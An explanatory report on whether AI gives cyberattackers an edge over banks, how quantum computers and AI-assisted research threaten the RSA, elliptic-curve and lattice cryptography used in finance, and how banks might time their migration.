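According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the four economists combined records of past cyberattacks with models' scores on cyber security tests and comparisons of the models' costs, but did not run their own hacking tests. Their argument is mainly about who can use AI, how cheaply and how quickly. Cheap AI agents make it easier to start an attack, while banks have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how they use them, and make decisions more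 slowly because they are regulated.

The study also found that Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cyber security tests four months after its release in April 2026, when Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos. Chinese models generally cost much less than American ones, and many are open-weight. But only the most advanced models did well on harder tests. Criminals with cheap models may therefore be able to scan thousands of firms for ordinary mistakes long before they can break into a well-run bank.

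The attack records are the weakest part of the evidence. They come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which collects publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. It omits many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment, although these are among the attacks banks have most reason to fear. The repository also widened its inclusion rules on 1 February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks, and reports of recent attacks arrive late. The authors disclose these limitations. Even a real increase in attacks would not show that AI had caused it.

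The cost argument is also questionable. If a run against Zero Energy can cost $50, a large bank can easily afford to test its own networks with the same kind of model. But it may not have enough people to check the model's findings and fix the flaws. That shortage would still favour attackers, but spending more on AI would not solve it.

Many euro area banks were poorly prepared to respond to cyberattacks. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. A deficiency can be minor, and the figures do not cover British banks outside the ECB's supervision. Tests of AI often carry the caveat that their results may not hold against well-defended targets, but these figures suggest that such targets are less common than one might hope.

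### Could AI help defenders as much as attackers?

There is a serious case that frontier AI could also help defenders. A software company can use it to search its own code, including code that attackers have never seen, and remove flaws before selling the product. When the company fixes a flaw in a widely used program, every customer who installs the patch benefits. Anthropic's model found long-standing flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If defenders fix such flaws first, attackers will have fewer to find.

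Defenders can also use AI to find mistakes people make when setting up systems. For two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for such mistakes in a test copy of the institute's own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This was one small exercise by an organisation with unusual expertise.

Defenders have also had better access to frontier AI so far. Developers have given some of their most capable models to trusted organisations first and added safeguards to the versions they sell to everyone else. But not all defenders have had this head start. Elderson complained in May that euro area banks had no access to Mythos, while JPMorgan Chase in the United States did. He also told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction".

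The main argument on the other side is that defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them. A bank has to deal with every serious flaw, including those in software it buys from others, because an attacker needs only one that it has missed. Each repair also goes through checks and tests that already take days or weeks. AI speeds up finding flaws much more than testing whether a new patch will disrupt payroll. The Bank of England warned in July that the balance could shift towards attackers if AI proved better at finding and exploiting weaknesses than at the slower work of repairing them safely. The ESRB thinks attackers may have the advantage in the short to medium term, because the software behind the financial system presumably contains many undiscovered flaws.

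In July the Bank set three conditions for defenders to keep their advantage: AI must not rapidly get better at attacking, attackers must not quickly gain access to it, and firms must adapt fast enough. The first condition no longer holds after Zero Energy. The second looks doubtful because Chinese models soon caught up with Mythos on simpler tests. There is little public evidence on whether British firms are adapting fast enough, and the ECB's review of euro area banks is discouraging.

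So attackers probably have the advantage for now, particularly against firms that patch slowly or run old systems. But none of the evidence here shows that AI has yet caused more successful attacks on banks, and the flat evasion scores suggest that a firm with good monitoring can still catch many intruders. In the longer term, either side could have the advantage, depending largely on whether firms learn to test and install patches as quickly as AI can find flaws.

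## How could a quantum computer break the cryptography that finance uses, and when?

Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones. Nobody has yet built a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, meaning one large and reliable enough to work out banks' private keys, and experts disagree about how soon someone will. The date matters more for some uses of cryptography than for others.

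### Why can't ordinary computers break these methods?

RSA, one of the two main families of public-key methods, relies on it being easy to multiply two prime numbers but hard to recover them from the product. The owner of a key picks two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with a public exponent, say 3. She then works out a private exponent, which must leave a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the public exponent and divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21.

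To sign a message whose fingerprint is 2, she calculates 2⁷, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 29. Anyone can check the signature by calculating 29³ and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 2. A forger needs the 7. To find it he needs the 20, and to find the 20 he has to discover that 33 is 3 × 11.

In RSA-2048, a common version, the published product is 2,048 binary digits long, or up to 617 decimal digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored so far has 896 binary digits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method, though this is an extrapolation.

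Elliptic-curve methods, the other main family, use points on a curve. The owner chooses a secret number as her private key, adds a public point to itself that many times and publishes the resulting point. She can do this quickly by repeated doubling, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to work back from the published point to the secret number. The best known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. There are better shortcuts for factoring, so RSA needs much longer keys for the same protection. Because elliptic-curve keys are shorter, a smaller quantum computer can break them.

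### How does Shor's algorithm factor 15?

Peter Shor's algorithm of 1994 turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it goes as follows:

1. Pick a number below 15 at random, say 7, and check that it shares no factor with 15. (If it did, as 6 does, the shared factor would already be the answer.)
2. Find out how often the powers of 7 repeat after division by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7, 4, 13, 1 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. This length is the period.
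3. Halve the period and calculate that power of 7, which is 7² = 49.
4. Subtract 1 and add 1, to get 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5. These are the two primes.

The last step works because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so 7⁴ − 1, which equals 48 × 50, must be a multiple of 15. Since 15 divides neither 48 nor 50, one of its prime factors must divide 48 and the other must divide 50. Some starting numbers fail, such as 14. The remainders of its powers repeat every two steps, but 14 + 1 is 15 itself, so the user has to pick another number. At least half of the possible starting numbers work, according to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026).

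An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except the second, which is the only step a quantum computer speeds up. For 15, the second step takes only four multiplications, but for RSA-2048 the period can be hundreds of digits long, so no computer could write out the remainders until they repeated.

To factor 15, the machine starts by putting eight qubits into a combination of all the numbers from 0 to 255. In a single pass over the whole combination, it then calculates the remainder when 7 to the power of each number is divided by 15. Reading the qubits at this point would give one random power and its remainder, which is no use, so the common description of this step as trying every answer at once is misleading.

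Instead the machine applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the parts of the combination interfere. Because the remainders repeat every four steps, all readings cancel out except 0, 64, 128 and 192, the multiples of 256 ÷ 4. An ordinary computer then divides the reading by 256, simplifies the fraction and takes the bottom number as the period. Readings of 64 and 192 give 1/4 and 3/4, so both yield the correct period, 4. A reading of 128 gives 1/2, and so the wrong period, 2, while 0 gives no information about the period. All four readings are equally likely, so half the runs succeed on average, and it is easy to check an answer and try again.

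The attack on elliptic curves uses the same method with two numbers instead of one. The quantum computer adds the public starting point to itself *a* times and subtracts the owner's public key *b* times, for a great many values of *a* and *b* at once. If the private key is 9, increasing *b* by 1 and *a* by 9 leaves the result unchanged, so finding the size of that repeating step reveals the key.

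There is no serious doubt about the mathematics of quantum attacks, only about the hardware. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalised the attacks on RSA-2048 and on P-256, a standard elliptic curve, in software that checks proofs line by line.

### Which methods would survive?

Shor's algorithm needs a repeating pattern, and nobody has found a suitable one in AES. AES is the fast cipher that encrypts most financial data once two machines share a key. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which searches for the key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so Grover's algorithm would need about 2⁶⁴ steps.

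Even at a millionth of a second per step, which is very optimistic for a quantum computer, that many steps would take about 585,000 years. Because the steps have to run one after another, splitting the search among a million machines would make it only a thousand times faster, and it would still take about 585 years. With a 256-bit key, the search is out of reach under any plausible assumptions.

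| Method | Typical use in finance | Effect of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Signatures, and key exchange in older systems | Broken |
| Elliptic-curve and older Diffie–Hellman methods | Agreeing secret keys, signatures | Broken |
| AES with 128-bit keys | Encrypting messages and stored files | Weaker in theory, probably safe in practice |
| AES with 256-bit keys | The same | Safe from known attacks |
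| Hash functions such as SHA-256 | Making the short fingerprint of a message | Slightly weaker, but still usable |
| Post-quantum methods | Replacing the first two rows | No known efficient quantum attack |

If two machines use an elliptic curve to agree on an AES key, an attacker who breaks the curve can get the key, however strong AES is. A file that a bank encrypts with AES on its own disks is safer, provided the bank did not protect the AES key with RSA. The post-quantum methods have had less scrutiny than RSA and might have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without a quantum computer. In early December, for example, Anthropic said that an AI model had cracked encryption meant for future use, according to *Rsa-2048* (Shaw, 2026).

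### Is stolen data or a forged signature the greater danger?

The law firm Freshfields quotes a Bank of England warning that quantum computing could make obsolete "the asymmetric cryptography algorithms underpinning the entire financial system". It adds that attackers are already using "harvest now, decrypt later", so payment systems that are secure today could be compromised in the future. This conflates two dangers, the later decryption of data collected today and the compromise of the payment systems themselves.

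In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, someone collects encrypted data today to read once a quantum computer can break the encryption. This threatens anything that must stay secret for years, such as medical details in an insurance claim, a customer's identity documents or the terms of a takeover. Moving to new cryptography later can't protect data the attacker has already copied. The attacker could read an old payment but not change it, because the money moved years ago.

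The time needed to break each key would also limit how much an attacker could read. Modern web connections agree on a new key for each session, so the attacker would have to break them one by one. If each key took 20 minutes, one machine could open 72 sessions a day, while a large bank handles millions. The first attackers would have to choose their targets carefully, and a link between two data centres that carries thousands of customer files under one key would be a much better target than one person's login. Older systems that use RSA to exchange keys are more exposed, because one broken key can open every session the attacker recorded.

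Forged signatures become a danger only once a quantum computer capable of forging them exists, but they could then affect everything that still relies on the old methods. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of elliptic-curve cryptography that include software updates, electronic passports, logins without passwords and the remote administration of cloud computers. Banks rely on most of these.

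An attacker who breaks one signing key can forge any number of signatures with it. The bank may not notice at first, because a forged signature is mathematically the same as a real one. A bank can normally cancel a stolen key and issue another, but an attacker with a quantum computer can break the new key too if it uses the same method.

For a payment system, forgery matters more than the exposure of old records. Participants could live with somebody reading last year's payments, but they can't operate if they can't tell a real instruction from a false one. Babbush and colleagues point out that traditional finance generally has several safeguards, whereas on a blockchain one forged signature can lead to an irreversible theft. A forger would also have to get the message into a bank's network, which is often private. These defences would stop many thefts, but they would help less if banks lost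 confidence in the messages themselves and began to hold back payments for manual checks.

Babbush and colleagues distinguish attacks on a transaction in transit, which must succeed within minutes, from attacks on public keys that stay exposed for a long time. The second kind matters more for banks, because the root keys used to certify all the others in a network often stay in use for ten years or more. Even a quantum computer that needed two weeks to break a root key would be fast enough.

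### How large a machine would it take?

These estimates usually assume one error in every thousand operations, but breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. To detect and correct the errors, engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit. Recent designs for breaking RSA-2048 need about 1,400 logical qubits, built from up to a million physical ones, or about 700 per logical qubit.

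In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. In May 2025, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, though the computation would take longer, at less than a week. Both estimates assume a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, an error rate of 0.1%, and a round of error correction every millionth of a second. The savings came from doing the arithmetic approximately and in small pieces, storing idle qubits more densely, and using fewer qubits to prepare the special states that some operations consume.

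Several teams published lower estimates in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), from February, puts the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 at fewer than 100,000 qubits and a month. In October, Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French quantum computer company Alice & Bob, put it at 22,593 qubits and just over three days. In November, Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, returned to Gidney's hardware assumptions and estimated that the attack would take 2.7 days with just under a million qubits, or 16 hours with about 3.2 million.

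| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid |
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Flat grid |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Long-range connections |
| Babbush and colleagues, April 2026 version | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Flat grid |
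| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 29,600 | About 1 hour | Cat qubits |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 997,192 | 2.7 days | Flat grid |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 3.2 million | 16 hours | Flat grid |

The table makes progress on RSA-2048 in 2026 look faster than it was. On the flat grid, the number of qubits needed has barely changed since May 2025, and Sharma and Lau's smaller machine is only about 14% faster than Gidney's design when they run both through the same model. The much lower qubit counts come mostly from assuming better hardware. The Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, some far away, and Babbush and colleagues note that it relies on error-correcting codes that still lack efficient decoding software.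 Cat qubits suppress one of the two main kinds of error by themselves, which leaves less to correct. But Alice & Bob's main estimate assumes that this kind of error affects a given qubit about once a century, far less often than anyone has achieved. If it happened about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

A design that needs few qubits can also take a very long time to run. In 2026 Madelyn Cain and colleagues proposed running Shor's algorithm on as few as 10,000 qubits made from single atoms. According to Sharma and Lau, two versions of that processor would take about 25 and 110 years to factor RSA-2048, although a separate parallel design would take 97 days.

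Elliptic curves are different because the algorithms for breaking them have themselves improved a great deal. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated in 2026 that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve, almost 20 times fewer than the earlier estimate they compare it with. They thought the details too dangerous to publish, so they released a cryptographic proof that they had a working design without revealing the design. But *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that an independent, openly published method requiring comparable resources followed in June.

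The newest paper on breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 25 November 2026), examines whether a less reliable machine could do the job in several shorter runs. The baseline design needs 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million resource-intensive logic operations in a single run. The paper splits the work into 102 runs, each needing 1,246 logical qubits and 12 million operations. The whole attack takes nearly nine times as much computing as the baseline, but each run is almost four times smaller, so the machine can make errors almost four times as often. Part of this saving depends on symmetries in Bitcoin's curve that P-256, which is more common in banking, does not have.

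So elliptic-curve cryptography may well be broken before RSA-2048. Replacing RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys would not make a bank any safer against this threat.

### How close is the hardware?

Today's quantum computers are far too limited to break RSA-2048. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports how many operations of a standard kind of random program each machine tested could run before errors spoiled the result. Google's Willow managed 216, IBM's machine 204 and Quantinuum's Helios 1,504. By the same measure, breaking RSA-2048 would take about 250 million operations, about 170,000 times as many as Helios managed.

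Error correction is supposed to close this gap, and it has begun to work. In October, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reported tests in which Helios stored a single logical qubit. The logical qubit's error rate per round of correction fell from 550 in a million with 13 physical qubits to 38 in a million with 37, and to about 5 in a million with 73. Each increase in size cut errors about twelvefold, a trend that matches the theory, though the 73-qubit figure rests on only three failures in 29,000 trials.

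Breaking a 256-bit curve with the design Guang and colleagues use as a baseline would need an error rate well below one in 57 billion per logical qubit per operation. If errors kept falling twelvefold with each increase in size, five or six more increases would reach about that level and require roughly 500 physical qubits for each logical one. Helios has 98 physical qubits in total. It is also slow, and Ivezic (2026) argues in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* that speed is now the constraint for this approach.

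Storing a qubit is also easier than computing with it. *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2026) describes an attempt to add small numbers on Helios. With error correction and an extra check on the answer, the machine made fewer mistakes than without correction, but only for numbers of up to three binary digits. When Proctor and colleagues ran their test on error-corrected qubits, Helios managed 40 operations, far fewer than without correction. At this stage, error correction does more harm than good in most computations.

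### When do experts expect a capable machine?

Forecasts vary widely. In December 2024 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, published a survey of 32 experts by Michele Mosca and Marco Piani. On average, the experts put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer by the end of 2034 at between 19% and 34%, depending on how their answers are interpreted. In November 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it a live possibility that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the US presidential election of 2028. That would be much easier than breaking the cryptography in use, because factoring the number 15 would count. Pappalardo and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that factoring RSA-2048 would become a practical test of quantum computers "in a few years", but their company sells such machines.

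The survey is the most useful of these because it gives probabilities, but it is two years old and came before all the lower estimates of 2025 and 2026. If it were repeated, the probabilities would likely be higher.

The sceptics also have good reasons for caution. Proctor and colleagues calculate that if the performance of machines without error correction kept doubling at its recent pace, every 1.4 years for Quantinuum and every 2.1 for IBM, it would not reach the level needed for useful problems such as breaking RSA-2048 until between 2050 and 2070. The resource estimates describe machines that nobody has built. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's estimate assumes a perfect grid, while real chips have defective qubits that the design must work around. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the largest number anyone has factored with Shor's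 algorithm on real hardware is 21.

Claims of progress in quantum computing do not always last. In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit experiment had beaten ordinary computers. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) describes how researchers soon calculated the results of the experiment's first version on ordinary computers.

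The projection to 2050 or later is weaker than it looks because it leaves out error correction. Proctor and colleagues expect uncorrected machines to reach a plateau and treat the slow trend as a reason to pursue error correction. Once logical qubits work well, each modest increase in size greatly reduces errors, so capability could rise much faster than before. The factoring record of 21 is also a poor guide. Engineers learn little from factoring slightly larger numbers on uncorrected machines, and a machine that could run millions of reliable operations would skip many intermediate sizes. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore propose a halfway test, an attack on an obsolete 512-bit method that would need about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes.

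AI may also bring forward the date when a quantum computer can break this cryptography. Sharma and Lau developed their circuits with a team of AI agents, and they cite another group that used a language model to search for more efficient ones. This work improves the algorithms, which are already more advanced than the machines available to run them, so it will probably bring the date forward less than better hardware would.

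A quantum computer that can break this cryptography therefore looks unlikely but possible before 2030, and quite plausible in the 2030s. Nobody has the evidence to name a year. A government that built one would have good reason to keep it secret, so the public might learn of it late.

### How can a bank decide without knowing the date?

Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the expert survey, proposed a rule for judging whether data is at risk. It is at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to migrate to new cryptography exceed the years until a quantum computer can break current cryptography.

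Suppose a bank must protect a mortgage file, which holds a borrower's income, debts and identity documents, for the 25 years of the loan and six years after that, or 31 years in total. Suppose also that migration takes nine years, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035, and that a capable machine arrives in 15 years, at the end of 2041. A file that the bank sends over a network today must stay secret until 2057, but an attacker who recorded it could read it 16 years before then. That file would be safe only if the machine were more than 31 years away. A file sent in the last days of the migration would be safe only if the machine were more than 31 + 9 = 40 years away, rather than 15, which is why the rule adds the two periods together.

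If the bank finished in three years instead of nine, the sum would still be 34 and the rule would give the same result, but the bank would have sent six fewer years of files under the old encryption. The rule shows whether there is a problem, but not how many customers it affects. It also assumes that somebody recorded the data, which is far more likely for some banks and customers than for others.

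Even if the details of a payment that settles the same day had to stay secret for a day, that is close to zero years, so the sum is 0 + 9 = 9. This is less than 15, so the payment is safe by Mosca's rule.

That answer is reasonable for secrecy, but a payment depends mainly on a signature that nobody can forge when the bank acts on it, and the rule as stated does not cover this. If the machine arrived in seven years and migration took nine, an attacker could spend two years forging instructions for any payment that still relied on the old signatures, including payments first planned after the attacker broke the key.

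A better test for payments is whether every participant will have stopped accepting the old signatures before a capable quantum computer exists. Adding new signatures is not enough, because a forger will use the old kind if a settlement system accepts both. The system stays exposed until its slowest participant has moved to the new kind and the operator can switch the old one off. Equipment can delay this further, because a card terminal or security module that can check only old signatures remains a weak point until somebody replaces it. If a bank buys one in 2028 and keeps it for 12 years, the weak point lasts until 2040.

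This test also has to allow for uncertainty about when a capable machine will arrive. The experts in the 2024 survey put the chance of one by the end of 2034 at roughly a fifth to a third. A payment system that planned to keep its old signatures until the end of 2035 would accept at least that much risk of switching too late. A small firm might reasonably accept that risk for some of its records, but it is very high for a system that all the other banks depend on.

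## Can AI weaken cryptography before quantum computers do?

AI can help people attack cryptography on ordinary computers, so some of the methods banks use might fail before anyone builds a large quantum computer. The AI results published in 2026 broke little that banks should still use. However, in December the US government disclosed that AI companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. It did not name the methods affected.

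### How could AI weaken cryptography?

The most serious possibility is that AI finds a faster way to solve the mathematical problems that cryptography relies on. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, or that there is no quick way to work out a private key on an elliptic curve. Cryptographers trust these problems because capable people have failed to solve them for decades, and AI models now offer a new way to attack them. If a model found a method that took 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, no patch would help, and everyone would need longer keys or a different cryptographic method.

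AI can also make a known attack run faster, for example by rewriting the program for cheaper hardware. The number of steps stays about the same, which limits the gain. A 1,000-fold speedup would be a major engineering achievement, but RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the current record, so speeding up known attacks mainly threatens keys that were already too short.

AI can also find mistakes in the software that carries out the cryptography. A program may use sound mathematics and still pick predictable private keys, or accept a signature without checking it properly. According to the cryptocurrency news site Brave New Coin, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found weaknesses in the most widely used cryptography libraries, the ready-made code that other programs rely on. The weaknesses affected software for TLS, which protects web connections, and SSH, which administrators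 use to control computers remotely. Such a flaw can expose a bank immediately, but a patch can fix it, so the danger is much like that of any other software vulnerability.

### Which methods did AI weaken before December?

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks its researchers developed with Mythos Preview. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model did most of the research itself, while people chose the direction, supplied the computing power and checked the results.

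The more damaging attack was on HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures. It was one of nine candidates for additional signature standards at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards much of the world follows. The attack used a symmetry that HAWK's designers had missed. CyberScoop reports that the attack halved the keys' effective strength, so they would have to be twice as long to give the same protection. Cryptographers express strength as an exponent of two, so halving it would reduce an attack of 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded attacker might manage.

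Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They withdrew HAWK in July, as *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) describes. No live system depended on HAWK, but it had survived two rounds of expert review before an AI model found the flaw.

The other July result was an attack on the AES cipher. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles data in ten rounds. The attack works only on a simplified version with seven rounds, so full AES is still safe. Even against the simplified version, an attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt an impractical number of specially chosen messages.

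In September, AI helped break the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number twice in 16 days. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and ran it on idle machines.

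These records came from faster engineering, not a new mathematical method. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much computing to factor as an 896-bit one, according to the standard formula for the running time of the best known method. Weis concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs. That seems reasonable, since getting 30 times as much computing mostly takes money. Breaking RSA-2048 would still take more than a billion times as much computing as breaking a 1,024-bit key.

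Google DeepMind announced two more weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA in early November. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that AI agents, guided by human experts, found them within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring keys in bulk, which lets an attacker share work between many keys and so do less work for each. US standards ruled out 1,024-bit RSA for new signatures after 2013, so banks should no longer depend on it, but old equipment and forgotten internal systems may still use it.

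### What did Anthropic's lattice papers show?

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind the main replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. An internal research version of Claude found the results, which concern ML-KEM, NIST's standard for agreeing secret keys, and ML-DSA, one of its standards for digital signatures.

Both standards rely on equations that contain small errors. Suppose a private key consists of two numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and everyone works with remainders after dividing by 23. The owner publishes three equations whose answers may each be wrong by 1:

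- 4x + 7y ≈ 2
- 9x + 2y ≈ 13
- 6x + 11y ≈ 4

If the answers were exact, anyone could find the private key with school algebra. Here the same algebra on the first two equations gives the wrong values, x = 2 and y = 9, which would make the third answer 19 instead of 4. Only x = 3 and y = 5 fit all three equations to within 1. With numbers this small, an attacker can try all 529 pairs. ML-KEM hides up to 1,024 numbers, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

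Mathematicians picture these equations as a lattice, a grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To keep keys short, ML-KEM and ML-DSA generate many of the numbers in their equations from a shorter list, using a pattern of shifts and changes of sign. After a row containing 4 and 7, for example, the next might contain −7 and 4. Lattices with this kind of pattern are called module lattices. Unstructured lattices have no such pattern, so they need longer keys but may give an attacker less to exploit.

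The most important new result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern to solve certain module-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means that its running time grows much more slowly with key size than that of earlier attacks. The fullest independent account is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. Anthropic had shared the results with several of them two weeks before publication.

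But an attack whose number of steps grows slowly with key size can still take far more steps for smaller keys. The table illustrates this with invented formulas. The old attack takes 2 to the power of *n*/4 steps, where *n* is the key size, and the new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ *n*)³.

| Size of key (*n*) | Steps for old attack | Steps for new attack | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | Old |
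| 4,096 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁷²⁸ | Old |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ | New |
| 65,536 | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | New |

In this example, the new attack needs less computation than the old one only for keys far larger than anyone uses, and at those sizes neither attack is practical. CIRG describes the real algorithm similarly, saying that against ML-KEM and ML-DSA it needs "vastly more computation" than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The new algorithm therefore doesn't reduce the computation needed to break keys of the sizes in use.

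The algorithm also needs a quantum computer with billions of logical qubits or more, according to the internet company Cloudflare (*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*, 2026). That is about a million times as many as recent designs need to break RSA-2048. News reports that AI had "cracked" encryption meant for future use, including Shaw's, were therefore misleading. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits also concluded, the day after publication, that the results do not break lattice cryptography (*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026).

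Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, and adds that other results in the papers strengthen the theory behind them.

Still, the result raises some concern about module lattices. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the real standards easier to break. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), the work lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, though the company still rates both standards among the strongest available. If a much better version of the attack appeared, longer keys might not help much, because the work needed to break them grows slowly with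 key size, so each increase adds less protection than people had believed. Users might then need a different method.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also urged cryptographers to revisit their projections, given how quickly AI tools are improving.

### Which weaknesses did the US government warn about?

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and called this a significant threat alongside quantum computing. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare", according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite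 Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies backed the call to move faster.

In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the US civilian cyber security agency, CISA, judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. This is compatible with the NSA's advice, because a threat can be significant without being immediate. The wording also does not rule out an immediate but narrow threat.

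The warning was about weaknesses other than those in the lattice papers, although many people assumed it was about the papers because they had appeared two days earlier. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) explained that researchers at the two companies had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of cryptography that protects the internet today, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

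The statement does not name the methods affected, so outsiders have looked for clues. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. These include P-256 and X25519, two 256-bit curves common on the web. One cryptographer, in a post he called "hastily drafted", inferred that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Because AI companies had found the attack, he also inferred that it runs on ordinary computers.

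That second inference is weak, since Anthropic's lattice result also came from an AI model and needs a quantum computer. The NSA describes the discoveries as separate from the quantum threat, which is a better reason to reach the same conclusion. The list itself may not reflect a new discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026) say in *Feds* that the government had not approved the listed methods for its own use, so the NSA might have written much the same list anyway. The security company Bitsight reads it as a checklist, not as a claim that anyone has broken the methods.

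Google's behaviour suggests more concern. On 3 December its Chrome team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will no longer trust certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for a website's identity) that use P-256 keys. Visitors to a site that has not replaced its certificate by then will see a full-page warning. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Companies rarely take on such expensive work so quickly without a strong reason, which could be a weakness in 256-bit curves or a general expectation that AI will soon find more weaknesses.

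It is also unclear what "not an immediate threat" means. The attacks may be too expensive to carry out, or they may be practical but known only to people who will keep them secret. Secrecy would not protect against them for long. If two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, a third with a comparable model could probably find them too, and Anthropic points out in its statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

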